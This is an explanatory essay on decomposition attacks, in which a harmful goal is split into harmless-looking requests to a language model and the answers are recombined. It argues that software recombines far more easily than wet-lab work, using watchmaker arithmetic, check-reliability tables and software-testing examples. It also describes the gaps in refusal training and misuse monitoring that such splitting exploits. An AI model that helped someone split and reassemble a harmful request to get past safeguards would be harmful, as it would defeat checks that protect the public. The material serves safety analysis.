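# Why recombining fragments is easier for software than for physical weapons

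## Splitting a harmful goal into harmless requests

A large language model is a computer program that answers requests in ordinary language. Its developers first train it on a very large body of text, then train it further to make its answers useful and, as far as possible, safe. Part of that further training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, so it should refuse someone who asks outright for help with a weapon or a computer break-in.

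If a model refuses a harmful request, the person can still split the goal into smaller, harmless-looking questions that an honest person might also ask, get a model to answer them, and try to combine the answers. This is called a decomposition attack. Each answer is a fragment, and joining the fragments into something that works in the world is recombination. Recombination seems to go well for computer code and badly for most work in a wet lab, a laboratory for hands-on work with living or chemical material.

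### Why a refusal can miss a split request

OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* describes how the company used to train its models either to comply fully with a prompt or to refuse it, depending on how harmful the prompt appeared. This worked quite well for openly harmful prompts but less well for dual-use questions, where the same words could serve a good or a bad purpose. OpenAI's example is a question about setting off fireworks, which might come from someone planning a July 4th display or from someone building explosives. An older model, o3, treated the question as innocent and answered it in full.

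For GPT-5, OpenAI switched to a training method that scores the model's answer instead of classifying the user's question. Training penalises answers that break the safety policy, with larger penalties for worse breaches, and rewards safe answers for being helpful. On the fireworks question, GPT-5 withheld the specifics and pointed the user to standards and manufacturers' data. OpenAI reports that GPT-5 was both safer and more helpful than o3, and that its remaining mistakes were less severe.

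Screening a model's answers is a real improvement when the answer itself is dangerous. It does much less against a decomposition attack, because usually no single answer is dangerous. If a user asks for an ordinary piece of code and gets one, a developer who looks only at that exchange has no grounds to block it, whether they judge the request or the answer.

Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University and a co-author make this point more generally in the essay *AI safety is not a model property*. They observe that, as text, a phishing email is just an email. The malicious part is the web page or attachment behind it, which the model never receives, so the only way to make a model refuse all phishing emails is to make it refuse to write emails. They think it is far easier to catch misuse afterwards, by reviewing all of an account's queries, perhaps hundreds, than to judge each query as it arrives.

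Developers already look beyond the single request to some extent. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published in August 2026 by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, maps five current practices: filtering the training data, applying techniques after a model's initial training, monitoring use, controlling who gets access, and evaluating models before release. Refusal training falls under only the second. But the wider approach has gaps too. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, judged that attacks on safeguards had become harder, but that users could still sometimes get harmful outputs by breaking requests into smaller steps. Monitoring one model also doesn't show how people use others. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2025), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations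 of Safe Models*, found for digital tasks that people can misuse models in combination even when each model is safe on its own.

The developers also regard the problem as unsolved. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that by late November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had paused general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers (programs that flag harmful use) fell short of the standard it wanted for more capable systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether someone can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the developers' safeguards and on how they test them. It also depends on the domain. If a safeguard lets through the same share of harmless-looking requests in programming as in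 biology, but fragments of code are easy to join and fragments of laboratory work are not, the requests it lets through will do far more damage in programming.

### Obtaining, joining, making it work

The worry that harmless pieces can form a harmful whole is older than language models. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) set rules for classified information in the United States. Under the order, officials could classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if it revealed an association or relationship that met the standard for secrecy and that the items did not reveal separately.

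That rule deals with what a reader can learn from pieces laid side by side, and a secret is out as soon as somebody understands it. A program or a weapon also has to work. For things of that sort it helps to separate three stages:

- **Obtaining:** the person gets the fragments, past whatever safeguards are in place.
- **Joining:** the person fits the fragments into one program, design or plan.
- **Making it work:** the person gets the result to do its job in the world, outside the conversation with the model.

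Discussions of safeguards often fail to distinguish splitting a harmful goal into requests from recombining the answers. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), for instance, defines a decomposition attack as a series of requests that together can accomplish a harmful intent, although none of them can do so individually. This definition suits a paper about monitoring, since a monitor has to act while the requests are still coming in. But it leaves out the work of combining the answers, which can take an afternoon in some domains and make up most of the project in others.

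The "Misuse Chain" in GovAI's *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* is a related scheme that also has three stages. In the first, malicious actors gain access to the capabilities they need to cause harm. Someone with a folder full of fragments may not have reached even this stage, because whether the fragments amount to a capability depends on whether that person can join them and make the result work.

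The rest of this section covers those two stages, joining the fragments and making the result work. It assumes that a patient person will obtain at least some fragments, and examines how useful they are. The usual measure is uplift, meaning how much more a person achieves with an AI model than with other available resources. A model could answer every question in a long series and still give very little uplift, either because the answers were already in the library or because the person could not make anything with them.

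### A program and a batch of beer

A small program that reads a bank statement and prints a summary of the month's spending might consist of ten functions, each of which a different person could write. A function is a named piece of code that takes some input and returns some output. One reads the file, another turns the text "3 March 2026" into a date the computer can sort, a third assigns each payment to a category, and the last prints the summary.

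The person assembling the program can run each function as soon as it arrives. Entering a date and looking at the result takes a second or two and uses up nothing. This is an example of a check, which is any test of whether a part or the whole works. If the function returns the wrong date, the programmer changes a line and runs it again.

The ten functions also have a fair chance of fitting together, because each has an interface, the agreed point where two parts meet. A function's interface is its inputs and outputs. Whoever writes the category function needs to know what form the dates arrive in, but not how the date function works. Clear interfaces are a large part of composability, the degree to which parts made separately work together without rework. Physical parts can be composable too. For example, a bolt from one factory fits a nut from another because both manufacturers follow the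 same standard for screw threads.

Brewing a batch of beer can also be divided into ten steps. The brewer cleans the equipment, crushes the grain, steeps it in hot water, drains off the sweet liquid, boils that with hops, cools it, adds yeast, leaves it to ferment, bottles it and stores the bottles. Along the way, the brewer can check the water temperature with a thermometer and roughly estimate how much sugar the yeast has used up with a floating gauge called a hydrometer. But the most important check is tasting the finished beer, perhaps five weeks after cleaning the equipment.

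Suppose the brewer did not clean a length of tubing properly. The tubing looks fine. The liquid that runs through it looks fine too, the yeast gets going on schedule, and in week five the beer is sour. This is a silent failure: a step that has gone wrong but gives no sign of it until much later, or ever. (The "or ever" is no exaggeration. A brewer whose beer comes out a little dull may never find out that it should have been better.)

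The brewer did check the tubing, by looking at it, so the comparison has to include how good each check is. One measure is the false pass rate, the share of faulty parts that a check accepts. Looking at tubing has a high false pass rate because contamination too small to see is enough to spoil a batch. The programmer's check can also miss faults, as when a date function handles 3 March correctly but fails on 29 February. But the programmer can try twenty more dates in a few minutes, while the brewer has no comparably easy way to improve on looking.

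Then comes the question of what to fix. Finding which part is to blame when the whole fails is fault localisation. The programmer runs the ten functions one by one and usually has the culprit the same day. The brewer with a sour batch has several suspects, among them the tubing, the fermenting vessel, the bottles and a slow cooling step. Changing one step per batch and waiting five weeks each time, a brewer who had to work through all ten steps would need fifty weeks. (Checking parts as they arrive also reduces the number of attempts that the whole requires, by a factor that grows quickly with the number of parts.)

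Beer is also less composable than software. Each brewing step passes a liquid to the next, and nobody has written down all the properties of that liquid that the next step depends on. The temperature of the steeping water affects how much of the sugar the yeast can use days later. A cooling method that suits a small pot is too slow for a big one. So ten steps taken from ten good brewers may well need adjusting before they make a good beer together, even though each step worked in its brewer's own kitchen.

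### Answers that are products and answers that are instructions

The software and physical cases also differ in what the model gives the user. If a user asks for a function that converts dates, the model writes the function, and the user can copy it unchanged into a file. A user who asks how to steep grain gets only instructions, which someone still has to carry out with a particular pot and a particular sack of grain.

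A correct software function works for an expert and a beginner alike, as long as both run it under the same conditions. But a correct brewing instruction can still produce bad beer if the brewer misreads it, has poor ingredients, or lacks the tacit knowledge (skill gained by doing or watching that is hard to put into words) that its author took for granted. A failed batch is also harder to diagnose than a failed function. The function's fault is in the text or in the machine that runs it, and the programmer can inspect the text, whereas the brewer first has to work out whether the advice or the brewing was bad.

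Narayanan's essay applies the same reasoning to biological weapons, arguing that the information is already on the internet and that the hard parts are obtaining materials, doing the laboratory work and completing all the later steps. The essay bases this argument on how such work is done and offers no measurements. Bengio and colleagues are more cautious. They report that some experts see equipment, regulated materials and carrying out complex procedures as significant remaining barriers for novices, but that it is still difficult to assess how much material barriers hold people back. They note that good evidence is scarce because laws and treaties restrict direct studies of weapons work, so researchers often measure how much AI helps with similar but harmless procedures.

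The line between product and instruction is not perfectly sharp. Code is a product, but code that works on its author's computer may fail on an unfamiliar one. An instruction also comes closer to being a product when a machine does more of the work. A recipe for a bread machine, for example, hardly needs a cook.

### The claim, and two ways it could be wrong

The hypothesis is that fragments recombine easily when they fit together at clear interfaces and the maker can check each part cheaply, quickly and reliably. Software usually meets both conditions, while most wet-lab work meets neither. If the hypothesis is right, a decomposition attack that yields equally good fragments in both domains should bring a person much closer to a working program than to a working physical weapon. Because the hypothesis is about these conditions and only indirectly about code and matter, it also predicts that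 a program nobody can test properly should be hard to recombine from fragments, like the beer, and that a physical object made from standard parts with a quick test should be easy to recombine, like the program.

Software may be harder to join than the ten-function example suggests. Two parts can each pass their own checks but fail together. If the date function writes 3 April as 03/04, and the category function reads the month first, the program files the payment under 4 March. Each function works as its author intended and no error message appears, so the failure is silent, although software is supposed to have few silent failures. Large programs also have many thousands of functions rather than ten. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues still reported that AI-generated code often includes bugs and that coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code with little supervision,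 regularly make errors. Such findings go out of date quickly, but if joining code at scale still took an experienced engineer, the advantage of software would be smaller than it looks.

The claim could also be wrong about physical work, which may be easier than the beer example suggests, or may be getting easier. Checks are slow and unreliable partly because of the instruments people have, and instruments improve. Suppliers can sell parts that already fit together. Bengio and colleagues note that AI agents can now operate laboratory equipment, which makes some laboratory instructions more like the bread-machine recipe. A home brewer with a kit of matched ingredients and a sensor that detected spoilage on the second day would be much closer to the programmer's situation.

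## Why checking each part makes the whole cheaper to assemble

For the home brewer, a sensor that detected spoilage on the second day would save more than waiting time. It would also save the work of every later step in a batch that was already lost, and the more steps there are, the more it would save. How much more is a matter of arithmetic, and the best-known version of the arithmetic concerns two imaginary watchmakers. Herbert Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, used them to explain why complex systems so often consist of parts within parts. (Simon was one of the founders of AI research and later won the Nobel Prize in economics.)

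### Hora and Tempus

Tempus and Hora both make watches of about 1,000 parts, and customers keep telephoning them. Tempus assembles each watch in one go. If he puts down an unfinished watch to answer the phone, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora puts ten parts together into a unit that holds together by itself, then ten of those units into a larger one, and finally ten larger units into a watch. When the phone rings, he loses only the unit he is working on, so he prospers while Tempus loses his shop.

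Simon supposed a 1% chance of an interruption while either man is adding a part. Write q for the chance of adding a part undisturbed, here 0.99, and S(k) for the average number of part-additions it takes to complete an assembly of k parts. Before the watchmaker can add the last part he has to assemble the other k − 1, which takes S(k − 1) additions on average. Then he tries to add the last one. With probability q he succeeds; otherwise everything falls apart and he goes through the whole sequence again. On average he goes through it 1/q times, so

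S(k) = (S(k − 1) + 1) / q, starting from S(0) = 0.

Working upwards from zero gives S(n) = 1/q + 1/q² + … + 1/qⁿ, and that series adds up to

S(n) = (q⁻ⁿ − 1) / (1 − q).

For Tempus, with n = 1,000, this comes to about 2.3 million additions per watch. Hora builds 111 units of ten (a hundred small ones, ten larger ones and the watch itself). Each unit takes 10.6 additions on average, so a watch takes him about 1,170. He makes nearly 2,000 watches in the time Tempus takes to make one.

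Simon's figure was 4,000. The derivation above comes from Saltzer's (1996) *Suggestions for classroom discussion of* *The Architecture of Complexity*, a reading guide for an MIT course on computer systems, which credits it to Tom Leighton and explains Simon's mistake. Simon compared what the two men lose per interruption, about 100 parts for Tempus and five for Hora, a ratio of 20. But Hora completes nine in ten of his units without interruption, and each of those still takes ten additions. His average attempt therefore takes about 9.6 additions, so the ratio should have been about 10, and Simon's answer was roughly twice the correct figure.

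The advantage also depends heavily on how often the phone rings, and Saltzer remarks that Simon picked numbers that would give a dramatic result. With one interruption per 1,000 additions instead of one per 100, the same formula shows that Tempus needs an average of about 1,720 additions per watch and Hora about 1,116, a ratio of only 1.5. With no interruptions, Tempus would be faster, because he needs 1,000 additions per watch while Hora, who also has to join subassemblies, needs 1,110. Simon did not take his numerical estimate seriously. When he applied the parable to biological evolution, he called its assumptions unrealistic but thought they understated the advantage of stable units, probably by a large factor.

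Dividing a system into units also allows what Saltzer calls delegation. His example is the naming of computers on the internet. One authority hands out "edu", whoever runs "edu" hands out "mit", and MIT names its own machines, so nobody has to keep a list of hundreds of millions of names. A decomposition attack is this kind of delegation, because the person gets the parts from elsewhere. Delegation doesn't provide stability, however. The person can build on a fragment, like one of Hora's units, only when they know that it is sound.

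### From interruptions to faulty fragments

Someone who joins fragments has no telephone to worry about. The danger is that a fragment is wrong. Suppose a project needs n fragments, and each attempt at a fragment comes out right with probability p, whatever happens with the others. (The values of p below are illustrations, not measurements of any model.)

If the maker has a perfect check for each part, they can keep trying the first part until it passes, then keep it and move on to the next. Each part takes 1/p tries on average, so all n parts take an average of n/p tries.

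Without part checks, the maker can test only the whole and has to produce all n parts before learning anything. The whole works only if every part is right, which has probability pⁿ, so the maker needs 1/pⁿ complete attempts on average. If each failure means remaking every part, the average total is n·p⁻ⁿ part-tries.

| Chance that a part is right | Parts | Part-tries with a perfect check per part | Part-tries with only a test of the whole |
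|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 20 | 10,240 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 12.5 | 93 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 25 | 1,735 |
| 0.95 | 10 | 10.5 | 17 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 21 | 56 |

If each part has a probability p = 0.8 of working, going from 10 parts to 20 doubles the work for a maker who can check each part, but multiplies it by almost nineteen for one who can't. With n parts, the maker who can't check them does 1/p^(n − 1) times as much work as the one who can, so each additional part multiplies that ratio by 1/p, or 1.25 in this case.

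Checking each part lets a maker discover a failure immediately and keep the good parts. Tempus gets only the first benefit, because an interruption destroys all his work, although he knows at once that it is lost. With ten parts and p = 0.8, finding out immediately cuts the work from 93 part-tries to about 42, by Simon's corrected formula. Keeping the good parts cuts it further, to 12.5. Physical processes often allow only the first saving. A brewer who notices at the cooling step that a batch has gone wrong can save the remaining effort, but not the grain and hops.

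Checking each part matters less when the parts are more reliable, but it still matters for large projects. If each fragment were right 99 times in 100, a ten-part project would take 10.1 part-tries with part checks and 11.1 without them. A 1,000-part project would take about 1,010 with checks and 23 million without. A more accurate model therefore lets someone assemble a larger project without checking each part, but there is still a limit to how large that project can be.

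### Checks that accept faulty parts

Real checks let some faulty parts through. Take 100 attempts at p = 0.8, of which 80 are right and 20 faulty, and a check that accepts every sound part but also accepts half the faulty ones. The maker ends up with 90 accepted parts, 80 of them good, so an accepted part is good with probability 0.89. In general, with a false pass rate of b, the probability is

p / (p + (1 − p)b).

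The whole needs all its accepted parts to be good, so for n parts this number has to be raised to the power n, and small differences grow. For ten parts at p = 0.8:

| False pass rate | An accepted part is good | The whole works at first assembly | Average part-tries, with a full restart after each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 12.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.998 | 0.98 | 13 |
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 16 |
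| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.31 | 36 |
| 1 (no check) | 0.80 | 0.11 | 93 |

Even a check that misses half of all faults reduces the average work from 93 attempts at making a part to 36. But a maker who relies on that check and has only one chance to assemble the whole will fail more than two times in three.

A check can also wrongly reject sound parts, which is usually a less serious mistake than passing faulty ones. If it rejects one sound part in five, the maker has to produce a quarter more parts, but the whole is no less likely to work.

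Running a weak check a second time helps if the second run can catch faults the first one missed. If two checks each miss half the faults, and miss them independently, together they miss only a quarter, and the ten-part whole works with probability 0.55 instead of 0.31. If both checks miss the same faults, the second adds nothing. A brewer who can't see the contamination in a tube won't find it by looking again. Expert judgement can have a similar problem. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, uses the word "fuzzy" for tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. The paper is about research on making AI systems safe, and it warns that AI agents could unintentionally produce convincing but badly misleading assessments. If the people who check the work all tend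 to make the same mistakes, adding more of them does little to lower the false pass rate.

The maker may also not know the false pass rate. Measuring it requires running the check on parts already known to be sound or unsound, and for hard tasks such parts are scarce. The talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* describes this problem in studies of whether AI can help people judge AI's work. Researchers want real-world tasks that are too difficult for people to judge unaided but have a known right answer, and such tasks are hard to find. Without parts of known quality, a maker whose parts all pass cannot tell whether they are sound or the check is missing flaws.

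### Waiting, and finding the part to blame

So far we have counted attempts at each part and ignored how long it takes to check them. For ten parts that each work with probability p = 0.8 per attempt, the maker runs 12.5 checks on average. With the same skill, the maker would spend under 15 minutes on checking if each check took a minute, but about three months if each took a week.

When checks are slow, testing only the whole can be faster than checking each part. Suppose a test takes a week whether it covers one part or ten, and making the parts takes almost no time. A ten-part project then takes about nine weeks if the maker tests only the whole and 12.5 if the maker checks each part, although testing only the whole uses 93 parts instead of 12.5. With twenty parts, checking each one is faster, at 25 weeks against 87. A brewer may therefore be reasonable to taste only the finished beer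 when the recipe is short, but that would be a terrible choice for a long recipe.

Checking many parts at the same time avoids much of the delay. If the maker checks all ten parts at once, then remakes the failures and checks those together, the work takes about 2.3 rounds on average, and twenty parts take only about 2.7. Ten functions written by different people can be tested this way, but ten brewing steps can't, because the cooling step needs the boiled liquid and the yeast needs the cooled liquid. Brewers can run several complete batches in parallel, but then they pay for every batch.

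When the whole fails, the maker can keep the good parts if there is a way to find the faulty one. Suppose exactly one of 16 parts is faulty. Testing them one at a time takes about eight tests on average. The maker can instead test eight parts together to learn which group of eight contains the fault, then keep halving that group until one part is left, which takes four tests. With 1,024 parts, halving takes ten tests and testing singly takes about 500. Programmers often search for faults this way. The method doesn't work for a beer recipe, because half the recipe doesn't make a beer that can be tasted. It requires interfaces that let the maker run half of the parts separately or replace the suspect half with one known to be good.

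A comment on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, an essay by the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, describes what happens without fault localisation. A hundred workers each make one component of an expensive product that the company can launch only once and that works only if all hundred components are right. When the product fails, the worker who made one small connector can't tell, even in hindsight, whether it caused the failure, and finding out which components failed would be a large and expensive project in itself. By the formula above, if each component had a 99% chance of being right, the launch would have only a 37% chance of succeeding.

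### Where the parts are not independent

All these numbers depend on an assumption of independence. Saltzer's derivation requires the chance of an interruption to be the same at every addition, whatever came before, and the fragment model requires the chance that each part is right to be unaffected by whether the others are. Neither condition holds exactly in practice, and some departures would raise the numbers while others would lower them.

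Faults may share a cause. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a person misunderstands the purpose of the project and gets all ten fragments wrong, and that otherwise all ten are right. Each part is still right with probability 0.8, but the whole now works 80% of the time instead of 11%. A maker who tests only the whole needs 12.5 part-tries on average, the same as one who checks every part. To the extent that errors cluster like this, the tables above exaggerate the value of checking parts.

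Repeated attempts may also not be independent. The figure of 1/p tries per part assumes that a second attempt has the same chance of success as the first. If a model gives the same wrong answer each time, or a brewer keeps making the same unnoticed mistake in handling the yeast, later attempts will fail too. A check is then useful mainly as a warning that the part is bad, because trying again won't produce a good one.

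The most serious problem for recombination is that parts can clash even when each is sound, so checking each part separately does not catch clashes. Simon defined a complex system roughly as one with many parts that interact "in a nonsimple way", so that knowing the properties of the parts doesn't make it easy to work out those of the whole. Suppose any two sound parts have a 1% chance of clashing. Ten parts form 45 pairs, and the chance that no pair clashes is 64%. Twenty parts form 190 pairs, and the chance is 15%. But if clear interfaces mean that each part can affect only the next one in line, ten parts have nine joins and twenty have nineteen, and the chances of no clash rise to 91% and 83%.

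This is why the hypothesis needs composability as well as easy checks. Interfaces keep the number of possible clashes roughly proportional to the number of parts. Without them, it grows with the square of the number of parts, and a maker with a perfect check for every part can still end up testing the whole repeatedly. Choosing where to put the interfaces can also be difficult. One of Saltzer's arguments against hierarchical design is that the correct hierarchy can be very hard to find among thousands of equally plausible wrong ones. Software and engineering standards have already settled many of these choices, but someone dividing up a new kind of project has to work them out.

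### Properties of a task that is easy to check

The quality of the checks and the resources they require are assumed inputs to the calculations above. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei lists five properties that make some tasks much easier to check than others, and most of them correspond to a quantity in those calculations.

| Property in Wei's list | What Wei means by it | Where it enters the joining of fragments |
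|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Everyone agrees what a good solution is | Whether a part check can exist at all |
| Fast to verify | A check takes a few seconds | The delay per check |
| Scalable to verify | Many solutions can go through the check at once | The number of rounds instead of the number of checks |
| Low noise | The verdict follows the quality of the solution closely | The false pass rate, and the rejection of sound parts |
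| Continuous reward | It is easy to rank solutions from worse to better | Whether a failed part shows how near it came |

One of Wei's examples is the geometry puzzle of finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven hexagons of a fixed size. A computer can instantly check whether a proposed arrangement fits, check thousands of arrangements at once, and rank them by the size of the outer hexagon. Google's AlphaEvolve, a system that proposes solutions and keeps improving the best ones, works on problems like this.

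Ranking parts can reveal progress that checking only whether they work would miss. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* reports giving twelve models from a three-year span the same task of reproducing a piece of research. When the results were judged only on whether they were useful, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. A finer measure showed steady improvement, visible years earlier. Similarly, a brewer who knows only whether each batch passed or failed can't tell nine failed batches apart, although the ninth may have been one small change away from a good one.

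Wei's "verifier's law" is about how AI systems learn, not how people assemble things. It holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, because training consists largely of making attempts and scoring them. Andrej Karpathy, another AI researcher, has a similar list of conditions for learning by practice, but his also requires that the task be resettable, so that a new attempt can start from scratch. A program can be reset for free, whereas a brewer has to buy more grain to start over.

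If Wei and Karpathy are right, easy checks help in two ways when a person joins fragments. They reduce the work lost to a faulty fragment, and they make faulty fragments rarer because developers could train the model more effectively in that domain. In the notation used earlier, a domain with good checks tends to have both a low b and a high p. Ten fragments at p = 0.95 with perfect part checks take 10.5 part-tries, while ten at p = 0.5 with only a test of the whole take about 10,000. Wei attributes the faster progress of the digital world, compared with the physical one, to how quickly people can try things out.

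The evidence for the law is weaker than the name suggests. Wei supports it by observing that AI has solved most of the popular benchmarks and that nearly all of these have the first four properties on his list. But he adds that a benchmark without those properties would have struggled to become popular, so researchers have mostly measured AI on tasks that are easy to check. *Benchmarking real work* makes the same complaint about tests of long software tasks, arguing that they contain too few tasks with unclear goals or difficult checks compared with real long-term programming work. The link between easy checking and strong performance is plausible and its mechanism is clear, but the benchmarks can't show how badly models do on tasks that are hard to check.

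### Several ways to be hard to check

Tasks that lack Wei's properties have little else in common. *Benchmarking real work* distinguishes tasks where nobody is sure what the goal is, such as choosing the best name for a brewery, from tasks where the goal is clear but it is hard to tell whether someone has reached it, such as detecting contamination in a tube.

Even when the goal is clear, a check may be difficult for several reasons. It may be expensive or slow. Wei's example of a slow check is testing a novel diet, which anyone can propose in a sentence but researchers would need years to test. A check may also be dangerous. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a member of the AI Security Institute's alignment team, points out that many tasks let people try something, observe the outcome and adjust, but that on some tasks the attempt itself is dangerous.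 A parachute maker faces a mild version of this problem. The decisive test is a jump, but a failed jump would be dangerous, so the maker tests with weights and inspects the seams, although these checks are less informative. Sometimes the information needed for a check is missing, as it is for the worker who made the connector.

These differences matter because money and better instruments can solve only some of the difficulties. A sensor can give a result sooner, and parallel equipment can cut ten weeks of checks to one, but neither can settle what makes a good brewery name. *Can we safely automate alignment research* draws a comparable scale for research, from tasks where success means raising a number, through ordinary experimental science, to conceptual work. It is fairly optimistic about the middle of the scale, on the grounds that humanity has a good record of evaluating ordinary science,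 though doing so is harder than reading off a score.

Most physical making, including work that relies on slow laboratory checks, falls near that middle. The maker knows what a good result is but lacks a quick and reliable test of each step. Software and physical work therefore differ in degree.

The makers of a product can also prepare checks in advance. Wei observes that reading somebody else's code to see whether it is right can take as long as writing it, but that with a good set of test cases anyone can check a new solution at once. Later makers can reuse a software test suite for every new attempt, so checking code is quick partly because other people have already written the tests.

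### Whether checking is easier than making

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, Wentworth disputes the common claim that checking is easier than making in general. If the claim were true, physical work should share software's advantage. He thinks many people took the claim from computer science, where most researchers believe that some problems have solutions that are easy to verify but hard to find. Those problems are in NP, which is roughly the class of problems with easily verified solutions. So the observation amounts to the much weaker claim that checking is easier than making where checking is easy.

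Wentworth's counterexample is a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running. Writing one is trivial, but no general method can decide for every program whether it halts.

Several commenters replied that the example is too extreme to say much about ordinary work. One compared it to a requirement that a pile of sand be more than six inches tall. It takes fine instruments to tell whether a pile of 6.0000001 inches qualifies, but the customer can ask for a taller one. Similarly, a customer who receives a program that may or may not halt can ask for one that obviously does. Another commenter would ask for a proof along with the program, and reject any proof that was too hard to follow.

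Wentworth answered that checking becomes hard when the checker has to cover every possible input, especially if the maker may be trying to fool the checker. His example was software security, where he thinks producing a safe program takes less work than confirming that a given program is safe. The first commenter accepted this but added that a security flaw may be very hard to find, yet is usually easy to confirm once somebody has pointed it out. A further reply observed that confirming individual flaws doesn't give anyone a reason to believe that none remain.

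Wentworth seems right that checking is sometimes harder than making. Wei agrees, giving the example of an essay that takes far longer to fact-check than to write. But the arithmetic of part checks depends only on how much time or money the checks take in a given domain and how often they pass a faulty part, not on whether checking is easier in general. If those figures are high, the same arithmetic shows how much the maker loses.

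The objection also matters less to someone who joins fragments of code than to someone who has to guarantee them. A company that sells software has to worry about every input a customer or intruder might supply. Someone who wants a program to do one job once can run it on that job and see whether it works, and faults that would appear in other circumstances don't matter. In a decomposition attack, the person who checks the parts also chose them, and normally has no reason to suspect a hidden trap in an ordinary-looking function.

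Someone who can't check a part has fewer alternatives when the work is physical. Wentworth argues in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* that most of the goods in his house, from the carpet to the refrigerator, are probably worse than they need to be in ways he didn't notice when he bought them. By his account, Paul Christiano, the researcher he disagrees with, would consider such hidden defects the exception. A commenter suggested that the answer depends on the domain, and that physical objects, especially complex ones such as air conditioners, are plausibly much harder to validate than a mathematical proof. It is also harder to ask for a simpler version, which worked for the pile of sand and the halting program. A programmer can reject a tangled function and ask for a simpler one that does the same job, but there is no simpler kind of yeast for a brewer who can't tell whether the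 yeast is healthy.

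## How software parts are joined and tested

A programmer can replace a tangled function with a simpler one if the program was designed so that the rest of it depends only on what the function returns. If every part instead depends on the internal details of every other part, the program is extremely hard to take apart.

### Interfaces and hidden internals

*On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972), by the computer scientist David Parnas, gives the classic advice on how to divide a program into modules, which are parts that one person or team can write separately. Parnas compared two ways of dividing a small program that prints an alphabetical index of titles. Each title appears once for every word in it, so a reader can find *The Wind in the Willows* under "wind" or "willows".

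The obvious way to divide the program is by step, with one module to read the titles, another to make the variants, another to sort them, and another to print the result. But all the modules work directly on the same table in memory, so a programmer who changes how the table stores the titles has to change every module. In Parnas's alternative, one module stores the titles and the others can access them only by calling its functions, so a change to the storage affects that module alone. He advised designers to list the decisions that are difficult, or that are likely to change, and to hide each one inside a single module. He thought it was almost always a mistake to start from a flowchart of the steps.

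A brewer has little choice but to start from the flowchart, because each step works on the liquid that the last one produced.

Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark, then both at Harvard Business School, worked out the economics of building products from separately designed parts in *Design Rules* (2000). Their main example is IBM's System/360, a family of computers from 1964. IBM first fixed how processors, disk drives and printers would connect, and its teams then designed the parts separately. Within a few years, other companies were selling drives that plugged into IBM's machines. Much of the value of such a design comes from mixing and matching parts. With two versions of each of ten parts, a maker can build 1,024 different products. Finding the best version of each part takes 20 tests if the maker can test parts separately, but might take all 1,024 if it can test only whole products.

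Baldwin and Clark also stress that good design rules take a lot of work to write, because the writer has to know how the parts depend on each other. Someone who assembles a program from fragments rarely has to do this work, since published file formats, network protocols and code libraries already supply the rules.

### Copies, repeat runs and undo

Software has several other properties that make its parts easy to check. For example, a copy of a function is identical to the original and costs almost nothing to make, so one check covers every copy. A brewer who tastes a good batch learns something about the recipe but still has to taste the next batch.

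A program also usually gives the same result each time it gets the same input. If it fails on a particular bank statement, the programmer can keep that statement and replay the failure, changing one thing at a time until it goes away. (There are exceptions. A program that depends on timing, or on messages from other computers, may fail one run in fifty, and programmers dread such faults because they can't produce them at will.)

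Undoing a change also takes almost no effort. Programmers keep earlier versions of their code, so after a bad change they lose only the work since the last good version. This makes each saved version like one of Hora's stable units. Programmers can also save the state of an entire simulated computer and restore it after an experiment wrecks it.

This makes it practical to keep a practice environment, a copy of a system on which mistakes harm nobody. Staff at the AI Security Institute spent two weeks running AI models against a staging copy of the institute's own research platform to see whether the models could find configuration mistakes. The staff found and fixed several real problems.

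Finally, when a program crashes, it often prints the file and line where it stopped, along with the chain of functions that led there. The fault may have occurred earlier. If the date function returns nothing, for example, the program may not stop until several steps later, in the function that sorts payments by date. Even so, the programmer has a handful of functions to check instead of the whole program. A coding agent can also use the message, reading the error, editing a line and running the code again without human supervision.

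### A small program from first draft to repair

The bank-statement program from the brewing comparison can show what each kind of test catches. Suppose a programmer has just received the function that converts amounts from text to numbers. It returns whole pence to avoid the small rounding errors computers make with fractions.

As a programmer writes code, the editing tools check it before anything runs. They flag a missing bracket or a misspelled name within a second or so. They can't check whether the function follows the right rule, because code that follows the wrong rule can still be valid.

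A unit test runs one function on inputs whose answers the programmer already knows. For example, a function that converts pounds to pence should turn the text "1,250.00" into 125,000. If it stops reading at the comma, it returns 100 instead. The test prints both numbers, the programmer corrects the function, and the test passes.

**Integration test.** An integration test runs several parts together. The programmer makes up a statement with five payments that add up to £84.20, and the program reports £8,420.00. The amount function correctly returns pence. The totals function adds whatever numbers it receives, and it passed its unit test by adding 10 and 20 to get 30, but whoever wrote it assumed the amounts would be in pounds. Neither unit test could have caught this, because the fault is in how the two functions fit together. It is easy to diagnose, though, because a total exactly a hundred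 times too large strongly suggests that pence were treated as pounds.

**Repair.** The programmer divides the total by 100 and reruns every test, including those that passed before. This practice, called regression testing, catches repairs that break something else. The average payment is now a hundred times too small because somebody had already divided by 100 there, and removing the extra division takes a minute.

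Finally, the programmer runs the program on a copy of a real bank statement and compares the result with the bank's closing balance. The two differ by £12 because the program counted a £6 refund as a purchase. Testing with the made-up statement could not have caught this error because that statement contained no refunds.

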